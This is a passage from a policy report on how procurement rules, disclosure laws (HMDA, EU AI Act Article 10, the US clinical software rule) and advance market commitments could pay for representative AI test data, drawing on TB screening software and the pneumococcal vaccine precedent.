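| People with TB whom the software flags | 18 | 135 |
| People without TB whom the software flags | 294 | 255 |
| Laboratory tests needed | 312 | 390 |
| Laboratory tests per person found | about 17 | about 3 |

A programme that can't afford 17 tests for each patient it finds might raise the threshold and accept missing more people. That choice depends on the programme's budget, so a vendor can't make it in advance for every country.

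WHO therefore advises programmes to check the threshold on their own population before relying on it. The toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* helps them do so. In Delhi, researchers compared qXR with six other products to choose a product and a threshold for the city's local clinics, according to *Validation of several TB-CAD chest-X-ray applications in individuals with presumptive TB*.

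If 2% of a community has TB, a programme doing the check must X-ray and laboratory-test 5,000 people to find 100 patients. If the software flags 90 of them, its true sensitivity in that population could still plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. A programme that could afford to test only 1,000 people would find about 20 patients, and that range would be more than twice as wide. FIND's donor has paid for the shared test, but each country has to pay for its own check, and the poorest countries are the most likely to skip it.

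Nguyen and colleagues add that programmes should repeat the check after any substantial software update. If a vendor releases a new version every year, every clinic that uses the software could therefore bear the cost of a yearly check.

### Children and clinics that still use film

Children under 15 are the largest group outside the recommendation. WHO left them out in 2021 and again in 2025 for lack of evidence. TB often looks different in children, who tend to have swollen lymph nodes or faint changes in the lung where adults may have obvious cavities. Software trained on adult X-rays may miss these signs. Young children also seldom cough up enough sputum for a laboratory to confirm the disease, which makes it harder to label test X-rays correctly.

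A ministry that follows WHO's advice therefore has no reason to ask vendors for results on children. The rule protects children from software that may not work on them, but it also leaves vendors without the incentive to be tested on children that they had for adults. A test set for children has to come first, and someone other than the buyers has to pay for it. FIND is working on one with Stellenbosch University in South Africa and the University of California, San Francisco. The *CAPTURE Study* page describes a pool of up to 11,000 X-rays from about 20 earlier studies, with about a third set aside for testing. Combining studies with different designs is difficult because some recorded symptoms or laboratory results that others did not.

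Poor clinics may also fall outside the recommendation because of their equipment. WHO did not know whether the software works on X-rays taken on film, and its advice covers only digital X-rays taken from the front or back. The CAPTURE collection accepts images from film machines, so it may show how much accuracy the software loses on them. The 2021 review also excluded TB outside the lungs and cases that a doctor had diagnosed without laboratory proof. None of the evidence before the panel showed whether the software could distinguish TB from other lung diseases, so a patient with lung cancer might go home with a reassuring result.

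### Vendors and buyers who struggle with the rules

Each new requirement adds a cost that a large vendor can absorb more easily than a small one. Under draft rules from WHO (2024), a vendor seeking prequalification must supply proof of its quality system and a regulator's authorisation for the exact version it submits. It must also list every earlier version used in its evidence and explain why later changes do not undermine the results. If those documents cost a vendor $200,000, it would have to sell 40 licences at InferRead's 2021 price to recover the cost. A start-up in Dhaka might never sell that many, even if its software worked very well on Bangladeshi X-rays.

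Bulk deals also favour established vendors. In August 2025 WHO still named the lack of cheap, accurate tools as the main obstacle to wider screening. In July 2026 the global health agency Unitaid and the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a non-profit organisation that negotiates lower medicine prices, announced agreements with the vendors Delft Imaging and DeepTek. The agreements cut annual costs by up to 65% and set one yearly fee per X-ray machine for unlimited use (CHAI, *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software*, 2026). Public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries can use them (EATG, 2026). They should help clinics a great deal, but other vendors will now find it harder to sell a better product at the old price.

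Rules can also lag behind the software. WHO's 2021 recommendation was based on products that had a CE mark by January 2020, and the next approvals came in June 2025. In between, vendors released new versions of all three original products, and many competitors appeared. By 2023, a buyer who insisted on the exact versions WHO had reviewed would have been buying old software, and one who accepted updates would have had to trust that they were no worse. FIND's reusable test could shorten the wait if WHO and its advisers reviewed results more often than every four years.

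Finally, buyers need staff who can interpret the evidence. The Global Fund (2021) wrote a briefing note for its own employees on helping grant recipients choose X-ray machines and software. WHO's prequalification draft covers only whether the software detects signs of TB. Health ministries would need their own studies to determine whether using it leads to better care.

### Buying chatbots and speech recognisers

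Governments in low- and middle-income countries buy about $5.4 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13% of their countries' output, according to *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The centre estimates that AI is a small but growing part of this. If language AI made up 0.01% of these purchases, governments would be spending $540 million a year on it. One per cent of that, $5.4 million, would pay for more than 130 projects like the one in which Alhanai and colleagues had tests translated into eight African languages.

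The centre distinguishes three kinds of purchase, which leave different room for a test:

- **Buy:** The government buys a finished product, such as a chatbot for a tax office. The vendor can report scores before anyone signs, so this is the closest match to TB software.
- **Build:** The government hires a firm to make something new. There is nothing to test yet, so the buyer has to judge the firm, though it could hold back the final payment until the product passes a test.
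- **Stimulate:** No firm serves the market, and the government tries to attract some, for instance with a prize for the best score on a shared test.

A health ministry in northern Nigeria might want a telephone line that answers pregnant women's questions in Hausa. Its tender could require the speech recogniser to get 90% of words right on ten hours of recorded calls from rural women, which no bidder would have heard. At African Next Voices' price, and with thorough checking, the recordings would cost about $7,300, or 1.5% of a $500,000 contract. The test would also need to include women of different ages and from several districts, for the same reason that tests of TB software need to include people with HIV.

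The next ministry to buy a Hausa service could use the same recordings, so it would save money by letting the first ministry pay for them. Buyers would then be free riding instead of developers. In the TB case, one donor paid for FIND's collection and many countries benefited. A regional health body could likewise pay for the Hausa recordings.

The health advice itself would be harder to test. A laboratory can determine whether someone has TB, and a Hausa speaker can determine what a caller said, but a question about bleeding in pregnancy may have several good answers. The ministry would need Hausa-speaking midwives to judge the answers, because Pariksha showed that language models are weaker at marking single answers.

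The Center for Global Development set out an agenda for the coming year and has not yet reported findings. It considers many buying guides out of date because experts wrote them more than five years ago, before large language models. It is also undecided on whether contracts should set a minimum test score. A minimum might let a government switch suppliers easily when a better product appears, but AI tests may change too fast for that, and governments might then do better to reward firms for being able to keep improving. Experience with TB software suggests that a contract could avoid part of this problem by naming the tester and the minimum accuracy while letting the tester replace the questions.

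Some organisations want to build the tests and the buying rules together. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, proposed a common test for AI that reads X-rays (ITU, 2023). In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), the Agency Fund and Endless Network launched a broader project, the AI Commons for Global Health, after a meeting at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy. Its founders complain that a developer in Ghana or Mozambique finds little relevant data and no benchmarks made for local patients (CHAI, *AI Commons for Global Health*, 2026).

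Four working groups have begun. One is designing a marketplace for health data from poorer countries, and another is designing a free blueprint for software that helps clinicians make decisions. The third is making tools to test whether a product works in a given place, and the fourth is writing guidance for governments that want to buy such products. The founders announced no budget for any of them. The third and fourth groups depend on each other, because a ministry can copy a clause requiring a minimum test score into its tender only once somebody has built the test, agreed to keep it secret and found the money to run it.

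## Disclosure required by law: US mortgage records and the EU AI Act

A disclosure rule is a law that makes firms publish or report data about how they or their systems treat people. It can bind every firm in a market, whereas a purchase condition binds only those that want to sell to a particular buyer. It carries penalties, unlike the voluntary reporting that some AI companies have promised, and it can reduce free riding because no firm is allowed to wait for its rivals to pay. Whether it produces a new test set depends on what firms have to hand over. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 makes lenders hand over a record of each application. The European Union's AI Act and a US rule on clinical software, both from 2024, mostly make firms describe their data.

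### What mortgage lenders report

The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas (cities and the counties around them) to report their home loan applications every year, including the ones they refused. Each record includes the loan's type, purpose and price, the lender's decision, the neighbourhood of the property, and the applicant's income, sex, race and ethnicity. The rules concentrate on large city lenders because of redlining, or discrimination against certain neighbourhoods, according to *The Value of HMDA Coverage of Home Lending in Rural Areas* (Johnson and Todd, 2019), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

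For 2025, 4,782 institutions reported mortgage data, according to the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators (FFIEC, 2026). Anyone can download the file, which has one line per application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the reporting rules, modifies the file before publication to protect borrowers' privacy, as its *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* explains.

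Lenders pay to collect and report the data. The CFPB's *Report on the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Rule Voluntary Review* (2023) estimated the ongoing cost per application at $0.47 for large lenders, $11 for mid-sized ones and $42 for small ones, in 2018 dollars. These figures come from a summary by NCRC, a fair-lending coalition that wants to keep the law. At these rates, a large lender with 100,000 applications would pay $47,000 a year, and a small one with 40 would pay $1,680. Lenders paid a total of about $67.3 million in 2018, nearly 1,700 times the cost of Alhanai and colleagues' eight-language project. About 45% of that total came from a new requirement to report lines of credit secured by a home.

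### Comparing refusals

A researcher looking for unequal treatment usually starts with the applications a lender refused. Suppose a lender received 1,000 applications each from Black and white borrowers, and the researcher sorts them by income.

| Income | Black applicants | Refusals | White applicants | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 700 | 168 (24%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Higher | 300 | 36 (12%) | 700 | 70 (10%) |
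| All | 1,000 | 204 (20.4%) | 1,000 | 130 (13%) |

The lender refused Black applicants 57% more often than white applicants overall, but only 20% more often within each income band, so income explains much of the gap but not all. The researcher would then adjust for loan size, neighbourhood and debts, usually with a statistical model that handles many factors at once.

A gap that remains after all this is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination. The public file leaves out credit scores, and the lender may have refused more Black applicants because their scores were lower on average. Regulators receive the scores and can check whether they explain the gap.

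Checking a lender's software is harder than checking its decisions. Many lenders use an automated underwriting system, a program that assesses whether an applicant qualifies. Lenders report the program's result to regulators, but the public file omits it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software or a loan officer caused a refusal. A researcher who has a copy of a lending model can run it on the applications in the file and compare refusal rates across groups, but would have to estimate the missing credit scores. Errors in those estimates could create or hide a gap between groups.

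The file also lacks the correct answers that a test set needs, because it records the lender's decision but not whether the borrower repaid the loan. Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. If a researcher scored a model on how often it matched the lenders' past decisions, a model that copied their unfair refusals would score well.

### The lenders that do not report

A bank, savings association or credit union has to report its 2026 lending only if it meets three conditions, which CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C) Adjustment to Asset-Size Exemption Threshold* (2026) and the underlying regulation set out:

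- It had more than $59 million in assets at the end of 2025.
- It had an office in a metropolitan area.
- It made at least 25 ordinary mortgages, or opened at least 200 lines of credit secured on a home, in each of the two previous years.

A credit union in Omaha with $40 million in assets is therefore exempt because of its size. A bank with $500 million in assets and branches only in rural Wyoming is exempt because of its location, however many loans it makes. A Denver lender that made 30 mortgages in 2024 and 20 in 2025 is exempt because it fell below the floor in one of the two years. The size and location rules both favour rural lenders. In 2009, 989 insured lenders were below the asset limit, and 70% of them were headquartered in rural counties, according to a Housing Assistance Council count that Johnson and Todd cite.

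Johnson and Todd measured how many rural loans the file misses by comparing it with two federal agencies' own counts of the loans they had backed, and with a 5% sample of Americans' credit records.

| Loans compared | Years | Area | Share found in the HMDA file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural home loans guaranteed by the Department of Agriculture | 2009–2016 | Rural areas | 83% |
| Home loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) | 2013–2014 | Counties outside metropolitan areas | 89% |
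| The same FHA loans | 2013–2014 | All counties | 95% |
| First mortgages in credit records | 2015 | Counties outside metropolitan areas | 88% |
| First mortgages in credit records | 2015 | Metropolitan counties | 93% |

Of the loans in the credit records, the file missed 12% outside metropolitan areas and 7% inside them. It therefore included most rural loans, but the gaps were larger in some counties. Of 1,906 counties outside metropolitan areas, 449 (24%) had fewer than 80% of their FHA loans in the file, and 40 had fewer than half. In Pershing County, Nevada, which is near a tribal community, the file held only 24% of the loans. In 11 of the 368 most remote counties, it held none.

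County figures are reliable only when the benchmark counts every loan. In an area with 1,000 adults, the credit sample covers about 50 people and one or two new mortgages a year. If the sample includes two new mortgages instead of one, the estimated coverage halves. Johnson and Todd therefore used the FHA's own counts to find the counties with the weakest coverage. Those comparisons also have errors, because lenders seem to have mislabelled some loans to American Indians as FHA loans, which would make coverage near reservations look better than it was.

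Johnson and Todd concluded that the file is useful for studying most rural areas. That is fair for broad trends in lending, but less so for discrimination. They counted loans made, so the comparison does not show how many refused applicants are missing. The file has 88% of the loans, but the exempt lenders that made the other 12% may treat people differently from the lenders that report, and the file has no data on whether they do. The figures also predate the floor of 25 mortgages, which came from a 2015 rule that excused 22% of the banks and credit unions that had been reporting, so coverage may be lower now.

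### Arguments over the threshold

In 2020 the CFPB raised the reporting threshold from 25 mortgages to 100. A federal court in Washington struck down the change on 23 September 2022 and restored the threshold of 25, according to the CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C); Judicial Vacatur of Coverage Threshold*. The court found that the bureau had not properly weighed the loss of data in rural and poorer areas where small lenders dominate, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports. It also noted that the smallest lenders were already exempt because of their low assets, which weakened the argument that the change would save them money.

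Exempting lenders with 25 to 49 mortgages would have saved them only about $2.0 million a year together, according to CFPB (2020), which had first printed $3.7 million by mistake. The corrected figure is about 3% of what the whole industry spent on reporting in 2018. Lenders with fewer than 100 mortgages appear to make relatively more loans on property in poorer neighbourhoods, according to CFPB's *HMDA Threshold Report Blog*. They also make more loans to investors, so some of the missing records would concern landlords, not poor families.

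Some small banks and credit unions that report are allowed to leave out almost all of the newer items, such as an applicant's debt-to-income ratio. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that these omissions had a limited effect on the data overall. The effect could be larger in a county where most lenders use the exemption.

In March 2026, President Trump ordered the CFPB to consider raising the asset limit for smaller banks, defined in the order as those with less than $100 billion in assets. The order did not itself change any threshold. The White House's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026) argues that the cost of complying with mortgage rules has driven banks out of the market and left some rural and low-income households without loans. According to NCRC, the CFPB's 2023 review found no evidence that HMDA reporting had made lenders leave. Other mortgage rules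 may well have done so, but that would be a weak reason to cut HMDA reporting.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit, screen job applicants or grade students. It requires developers to use training and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, given what the system is for. The data must also suit the people, place and setting the developer intends the system for. A firm that sells a credit model for farm households in Bulgaria could hardly justify testing it only on salaried customers in Sofia.

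To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a firm has to know which group each person belongs to, but European data protection law restricts the use of such information. In July 2026 an EU law called the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act to widen the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment lets firms use the information, whereas HMDA requires lenders to collect it from every applicant.

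The Omnibus also delayed Article 10. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the duties for most high-risk systems were due to start. National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* lists the parts of the Act that took effect on 2 December 2026, which concern new bans and the marking of synthetic media, not test data.

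As of December 2026, no firm has had to comply with Article 10, so there is no record of how firms interpret it. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write detailed standards. A firm that follows them can presume that it meets the law, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The effect of Article 10 will depend largely on how those standards define "sufficiently representative". A standard could require a minimum number of rural people in a test, or only a written explanation of why the firm thinks its data is adequate.

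Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had separate duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They must describe how they trained and tested a model, but the Act does not require every developer to test in particular languages or on particular groups. Several developers in Uppadhyay and colleagues' review reported no multilingual test, and a developer in that position could meet the documentation duty without adding one.

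### What the European public will see

| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Technical file on a high-risk system, describing its test data and results | Regulators, on request |
| Instructions for a high-risk system, including known accuracy for particular groups where appropriate | Organisations that use the system |
| Entry in an EU database, for most stand-alone high-risk systems | The public |
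| Technical documentation on a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office and national regulators, on request |
| Information for firms that build products on a general-purpose model | Those firms |
| Summary of the material used to train a general-purpose model | The public |

Developers who release a general-purpose model openly must still publish the summary, but they can skip the technical documentation and the information for other firms unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

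The public summary covers training data, so someone in Lithuania could learn roughly where a developer found its text, but not how well the model answers questions in Lithuanian. The summary might help reveal contamination if a developer names a website that hosts a public test. Developers keep their test items. If two firms sell credit models to rival banks, neither can run its model on the other's test data, and a university cannot run either model on either set.

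### The US rule on clinical software

American hospitals keep patient records in government-certified software, some of which includes tools that predict, for example, which patients are likely to develop a dangerous infection. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology published a rule on these tools (ONC, 2024). Developers had until 31 December 2024 to give users a plain-language description of each tool, on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The description had to cover the tool's intended use, unsuitable uses, training and test data, and use of information about patients' demographics and social circumstances.

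A nurse at a rural clinic might therefore learn that a developer had tested its infection warning on 12,000 patients from three city hospitals, which would be a good reason to treat the warning with care. But the rule did not require the developer to test on rural patients or share the 12,000 records, so the clinic could not use them to check another company's tool. The rule also covered only tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains.

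On 29 December 2025 the same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed to withdraw the requirement. The wider proposal would remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The office argued that the descriptions had shown no clinical benefit, and cited the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. But the deadline for supplying them had passed less than a year earlier, which left little time to measure a benefit.

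Public comments closed on 27 February 2026, according to ASTP/ONC. In late August, the office's website still described the change as a proposal, so the requirement probably remains in force. *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*, from Drummond Group, a company that certifies health software, tells developers not to remove their descriptions in the meantime.

### Collecting, testing and publishing

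A law can require firms to collect data, test on a named group, or publish the result. The four sets of rules combine these duties differently.

| Rules | Must firms collect new records? | Must they test on a named group? | What does the public receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDA | Yes, for every application | No | The records, with some details removed |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if existing data is unsuitable | The people for whom the firm intends the system | A database entry |
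| AI Act, general-purpose models | No | No | A summary of training data |
| US clinical software rule | No | No | Nothing directly, though users of the software see a description |

Outsiders can reuse data only if the law makes firms both collect records and release them. HMDA does this, which is why Johnson and Todd could check the file without asking any lender for permission. A law that requires a firm to test on a named group may well lead it to build a test set, but the firm can keep that set private. If the firm has to publish its result, buyers can compare its score with other firms' scores only if the firms used the same test questions. If one firm reports 92% accuracy on its own customers and another reports 88% on a different group, the second firm's system may still be better.

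To turn HMDA's records into a proper test set, somebody would have to match the loans to later repayment records and keep some of the matched records secret so that lenders could not train on them. HMDA provides no funding for this. The matched set would still lack repayment outcomes for refused applicants, who matter most in a study of discrimination. It would also be less useful because exempt lenders never reported some rural loans.

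A firm could comply with the AI Act without creating anything that others can use. It could test on records of its existing customers and describe them in the technical file, or buy a private dataset under a contract that forbids sharing. It could also narrow the system's stated purpose, because the data requirements in Article 10 depend on that purpose.

The greatest risk for groups with low purchasing power is that firms will narrow a product's stated purpose to exclude them. Suppose a firm sells software that assesses spoken claims for public benefits in Sweden. Adding a Sámi language, which few people speak, would bring in $5,000 in profit before testing, but a carefully checked speech test would cost about $7,300. The firm could restrict the stated purpose to Swedish and still comply with the law, leaving Sámi speakers with neither a test nor a product. Without Article 10, the firm might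 have sold them an untested product, which could have been worse than having none.

A public body could pay for the Sámi test and let every vendor use it. Alternatively, a law could make vendors deposit their test data with a regulator, which would run other firms' software on it, as NIST does with its photographs. This would spread the cost of testing and keep personal records private. Firms would object that they were paying to improve their rivals' products, although each would also gain from the others' deposits. The regulator would need computers, staff and a legal basis for holding sensitive records, and the AI Act provides no general scheme for this.

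Even a stricter law would cover only some of the populations that lack test data. The AI Act applies to firms anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, but Article 10 concerns the people and places for which they intend the system. A company that sells a credit model in both France and Mali must have test data that suits its French borrowers. The Act creates no such duty for its Malian borrowers, so Mali would have to pass its own law. Governments of small markets have less power to impose one because vendors can leave.

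## Advance market commitments: from pneumococcal vaccine to test data

A government in a small market cannot easily force AI vendors to test their products on its people, but it or a donor could pay them to. The donor could use push funding, as the Lacuna Fund did, or pull funding, money promised in advance and paid only for results. If a donor gives ten laboratories $1 million each and nine fail, it has spent $9 million on failures. If it promises $10 million to whichever laboratory succeeds, the laboratories bear the cost of failing, and the donor does not have to guess which is best.

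A prize is the simplest kind of pull funding. Under an advance market commitment, donors instead promise to buy a product at a set price, so its maker earns more when more people use it. Donors first tried this on a large scale with a pneumococcal vaccine, and several researchers want to do the same for test data.

### Why vaccine makers wanted a promise

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004, mainly for diseases such as malaria, whose victims have little money to spend. If a firm spends $300 million on a factory for a vaccine that costs $1 a dose to make, a health agency can then offer it $1.10 a dose. The firm does better to accept than to leave the factory idle, though it may never recover the $300 million. A firm that foresees this will build a small factory or none. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a promise that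 binds the buyer before the firm invests removes it.

In return, the firm agrees to keep its long-run price close to the cost of production. Otherwise poor countries might be unable to afford the vaccine once the donors' money ran out. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) sets out this reasoning and assesses how the first commitment turned out. All three authors helped to design that commitment, so their assessment is not independent.

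### How the pneumococcal commitment worked

In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. WHO estimated at the time that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. One vaccine already covered the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines for the strains found in poorer ones were in late-stage trials, so the donors needed firms to build factories more than to invent new vaccines.

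The commitment began in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. It covered 73 countries and worked in five steps:

1. The donors set minimum technical criteria, including the strains a vaccine had to cover, and an independent committee decided which vaccines met them.
2. UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, invited firms to sign ten-year supply contracts. Gavi expected the countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised a share of those doses got the same share of the fund. A promise of 30 million doses a year earned 15%, or $225 million.
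3. The firm received $7.00 for each early dose, made up of a $3.50 top-up from the fund and a long-run price of $3.50. The $225 million paid for top-ups on about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million in the contract.
4. After that, the firm had to supply the remaining doses for no more than $3.50 each.
5. Each country paid a small part of the long-run price, $0.20 a dose at first, and Gavi paid the rest from its other funds.

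A firm with this contract would have received $1.275 billion over ten years, an average of $4.25 a dose, if its price had stayed at the cap. The second step gave the firm a reason to build a large factory. With a plain subsidy on every dose, a single manufacturer could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists all eight contracts, signed between 2010 and 2020:

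| Firm | Contracts | Doses promised a year | Money from the fund | Long-run price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK (Britain) | 3 | 72 million | $540 million | $3.50 in 2010, $3.05 from 2017 |
| Pfizer (United States) | 4 | 93 million | $697.5 million | $3.50 in 2010, $2.90 from 2019 |
| Serum Institute of India | 1 | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

The lower Pfizer price is for its four-dose vial. The contracts total 1.75 billion doses, run until 2029 and used $1.31 billion of the $1.5 billion fund. The fund covered only part of the vaccine's cost. Of the $448 million Gavi sent UNICEF in 2019 for the vaccine and related costs, only $74 million came from the commitment, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. Donors who copy the design have to budget for the long-run price as well as the top-up.

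### Results by 2020

UNICEF bought 7 million doses of pneumococcal vaccine under the commitment in 2010 and 161 million in 2019. Purchases fell 14% to 139 million in 2020, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021). By then 60 of the 73 countries had introduced the vaccine. It reached 48% of the target children in those countries, compared with 47% worldwide, according to Gavi (2020).

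Gavi also estimated that by the end of 2020 the vaccine would have reached more than 225 million children and prevented more than 700,000 deaths. Kremer and colleagues give the same number of deaths but only "more than 150 million" children. The annual report gives 184 million children by the end of 2018, so their figure for children looks out of date or conservative. The report describes the 700,000 as future deaths that the vaccinations should avert, so that figure is a model's projection, not a count of children already saved.

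These figures measure the effect of the vaccine, not of the commitment. The commitment's effect depends on what would have happened without it, and Kremer and colleagues concede that they have no valid comparison. The best they could find was the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without a commitment. For each vaccine, the researchers divided coverage in the 73 countries by coverage worldwide, year by year after its introduction. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

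They then calculated that if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the slower rate, about 67 million fewer children would have received it. At three doses a child and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, the loss would have been more than 12 million years of healthy life.

That estimate depends on a single comparison, and the two vaccines may have differed in ways unrelated to the commitment. The measure also makes Gavi's countries look better if the rest of the world adopts a vaccine slowly, because they have less catching up to do. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, recommends testing the estimates under other assumptions.

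An independent team that evaluated the commitment for Gavi was more cautious after interviewing 71 experts and comparing the rollout with those of three other vaccines. Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the French edition of its report, concludes that the commitment probably raised coverage. But countries might have wanted the vaccine anyway because the disease was so common, and the officials who chose it hardly knew the commitment existed. GSK and Pfizer invested about $500 million in production, but had planned at least part of that before the launch. The evaluators found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines. The evidence for it is therefore strongest when the goal is to expand the supply of a nearly finished product.

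### Complaints about price and slow entry

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objected that most of the money went to two large companies with vaccines almost ready for sale. MSF calculated in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that Pfizer and GSK had received 82% of the fund, and blamed them for expanding production only as far as their contracts required. Between 2012 and 2014, supply fell short by up to 29 million doses and 23 countries had to delay the vaccine, so an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

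MSF considered $3.50 too high and complained that the designers had negotiated without knowing the firms' costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price at which a firm would have taken part, which can be well above its production cost. Donors also lose far more if a firm refuses than they save if it accepts a lower price. Suppose the donors had offered $2.00 and spent the savings on other health programmes that gained a year of healthy life for $1,638, the average annual income in Gavi's countries. According to the paper's appendix, the lower price would have been better only if the chance of refusal was below 1.5%, though the main text gives 4%. If the savings could have bought a healthy year for $150, the threshold would have been 25%.

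The result therefore depends heavily on what else the money could buy. The three economists also concede that at least one firm would probably have joined for less, since both firms kept supplying at about $3 a dose. But poorer countries in the Americas that bought outside the commitment paid $12 or more.

New makers arrived slowly. UNICEF held back part of the fund for them, but the Serum Institute's vaccine came in 2020, five years later than planned, and earned 5% of the money. Serum's executive director had predicted that large companies would take most of the fund, with "maybe a few crumbs left for us". Serum had also received substantial push funding, so its entry can't be credited to the commitment alone. Its vaccine cut the lowest price to $2.00 a dose, and later to $1.55, according to Stop Pneumonia's *The promise of reduced dose pneumococcal vaccination for children*, but few countries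 had switched to it.

### Two proposals to buy data in the same way

In *Public AI Training Data*, a short proposal on the website of Stanford University's AI institute, Mishra and Nair apply the idea to AI. They blame faults in face recognition and heart-attack prediction on unrepresentative training data. They argue that private firms won't invest in collecting better data because they have no guaranteed buyer. A government or a group of philanthropists could promise to be that buyer. The proposal includes no price and no method for checking that a dataset represents a population. It concerns training data, but a firm that might build a test set for poor farmers also lacks a guaranteed buyer.

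The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages*, from 2026, goes further and cites the pneumococcal vaccine as a precedent. It estimates that AI represents the languages and local conditions of four billion people poorly. One of its examples is a Rwandan mother who is most comfortable in Kinyarwanda but uses French words for health matters. The centre proposes a market that pays people to contribute local data and has four parts:

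- **Local validators:** Members of the community check each contribution, because a central office cannot judge whether a sentence would make sense to a farmer in rural Congo.
- **Payment by use:** Contributors earn more if their data helps more people to use a service.
- **Privacy:** The market protects contributors' identities and obtains their consent, for example by removing sensitive details from text or disguising voices.
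- **Feedback:** Services that use the data send back what they learn from their users' questions and replies.

The centre's researchers say they "don't have a complete design ready". Payment by use would require tracing one person's data through the training of a model to the quality of a service, and they have not solved how to do this. They also warn that validators could collude by approving each other's work whatever its quality.

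### One copy serves everyone

The vaccine commitment paid firms by the dose because every child needs their own doses, but a test set has to be made only once and everyone can use the same copy. With a single unit to buy, the top-up and the long-run price become one payment, which makes the commitment a prize. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so capping the price near the cost of production means publishing the test set for free. Test data also has no equivalent of the rule that rewarded firms for building large factories.

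A held-out test fits the vaccine model somewhat better, because its holder has to pay for computing and staff each time it tests a system. A donor could pay the holder extra for testing the first 50 systems in return for a promise to test later ones at cost. Payment by use would also be easier to arrange than for training data, since the holder knows how many systems it has tested. But developers mostly test in languages whose speakers they hope to sell to, so the donor would pay more for a tenth Hindi test than for a first one in Bambara. To avoid this, the donor would have to set much higher rates for neglected languages, which means choosing them in advance, as a grant-maker does.

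The quality of a test set is also harder to check than that of a vaccine. Clinical trials show whether a vaccine prevents illness, and buyers can rely on the result without meeting the patients. A donor in Geneva who receives 3,000 sentences in Hausa cannot tell whether they are good translations or a machine's output. At $1.15 an item, the average that Alhanai and colleagues paid for their African tests, a dishonest seller would earn $3,450 for an afternoon's work if two friends approved the file. The centre suggests using several reviewers in places that share a culture but are far apart, and monitoring the reviewers. That could work for Swahili, but in a language with only a handful of trained linguists, the reviewers probably know the seller.

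*AI4D -- African Language Dataset Challenge* (2020) describes an earlier donor-funded competition for African researchers to create datasets in the languages they speak. Software could not score the entries, so a panel of language-technology specialists reviewed them each month. They read a description of each dataset and awarded points for its balance, size and originality, and for how little digital text the language had. Judges can identify careless data collection this way, but a judge who does not speak the language would miss mistranslations.

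The most important difference is that competent teams already know how to write and check a test set, whereas in 2004 nobody knew which approach would produce a malaria vaccine. Pull funding is worth its complications when nobody knows what will work, because it makes firms bear the cost of failed attempts. Teams that build test sets mostly lack money for wages, and a promise to pay later doesn't help them much, because a university group in Bamako cannot borrow against it.

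### The price of tests in 300 languages

The eight-language African project paid about $5,000 per language in 2024. The table applies that price to 300 languages and adds ten hours of carefully checked test speech in each for $7,300. That is about $730 an hour, three times the price of African Next Voices. The table also allows for replacing a fifth of the material every year.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
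| Two translated text tests in each of 300 languages | $1.5 million |
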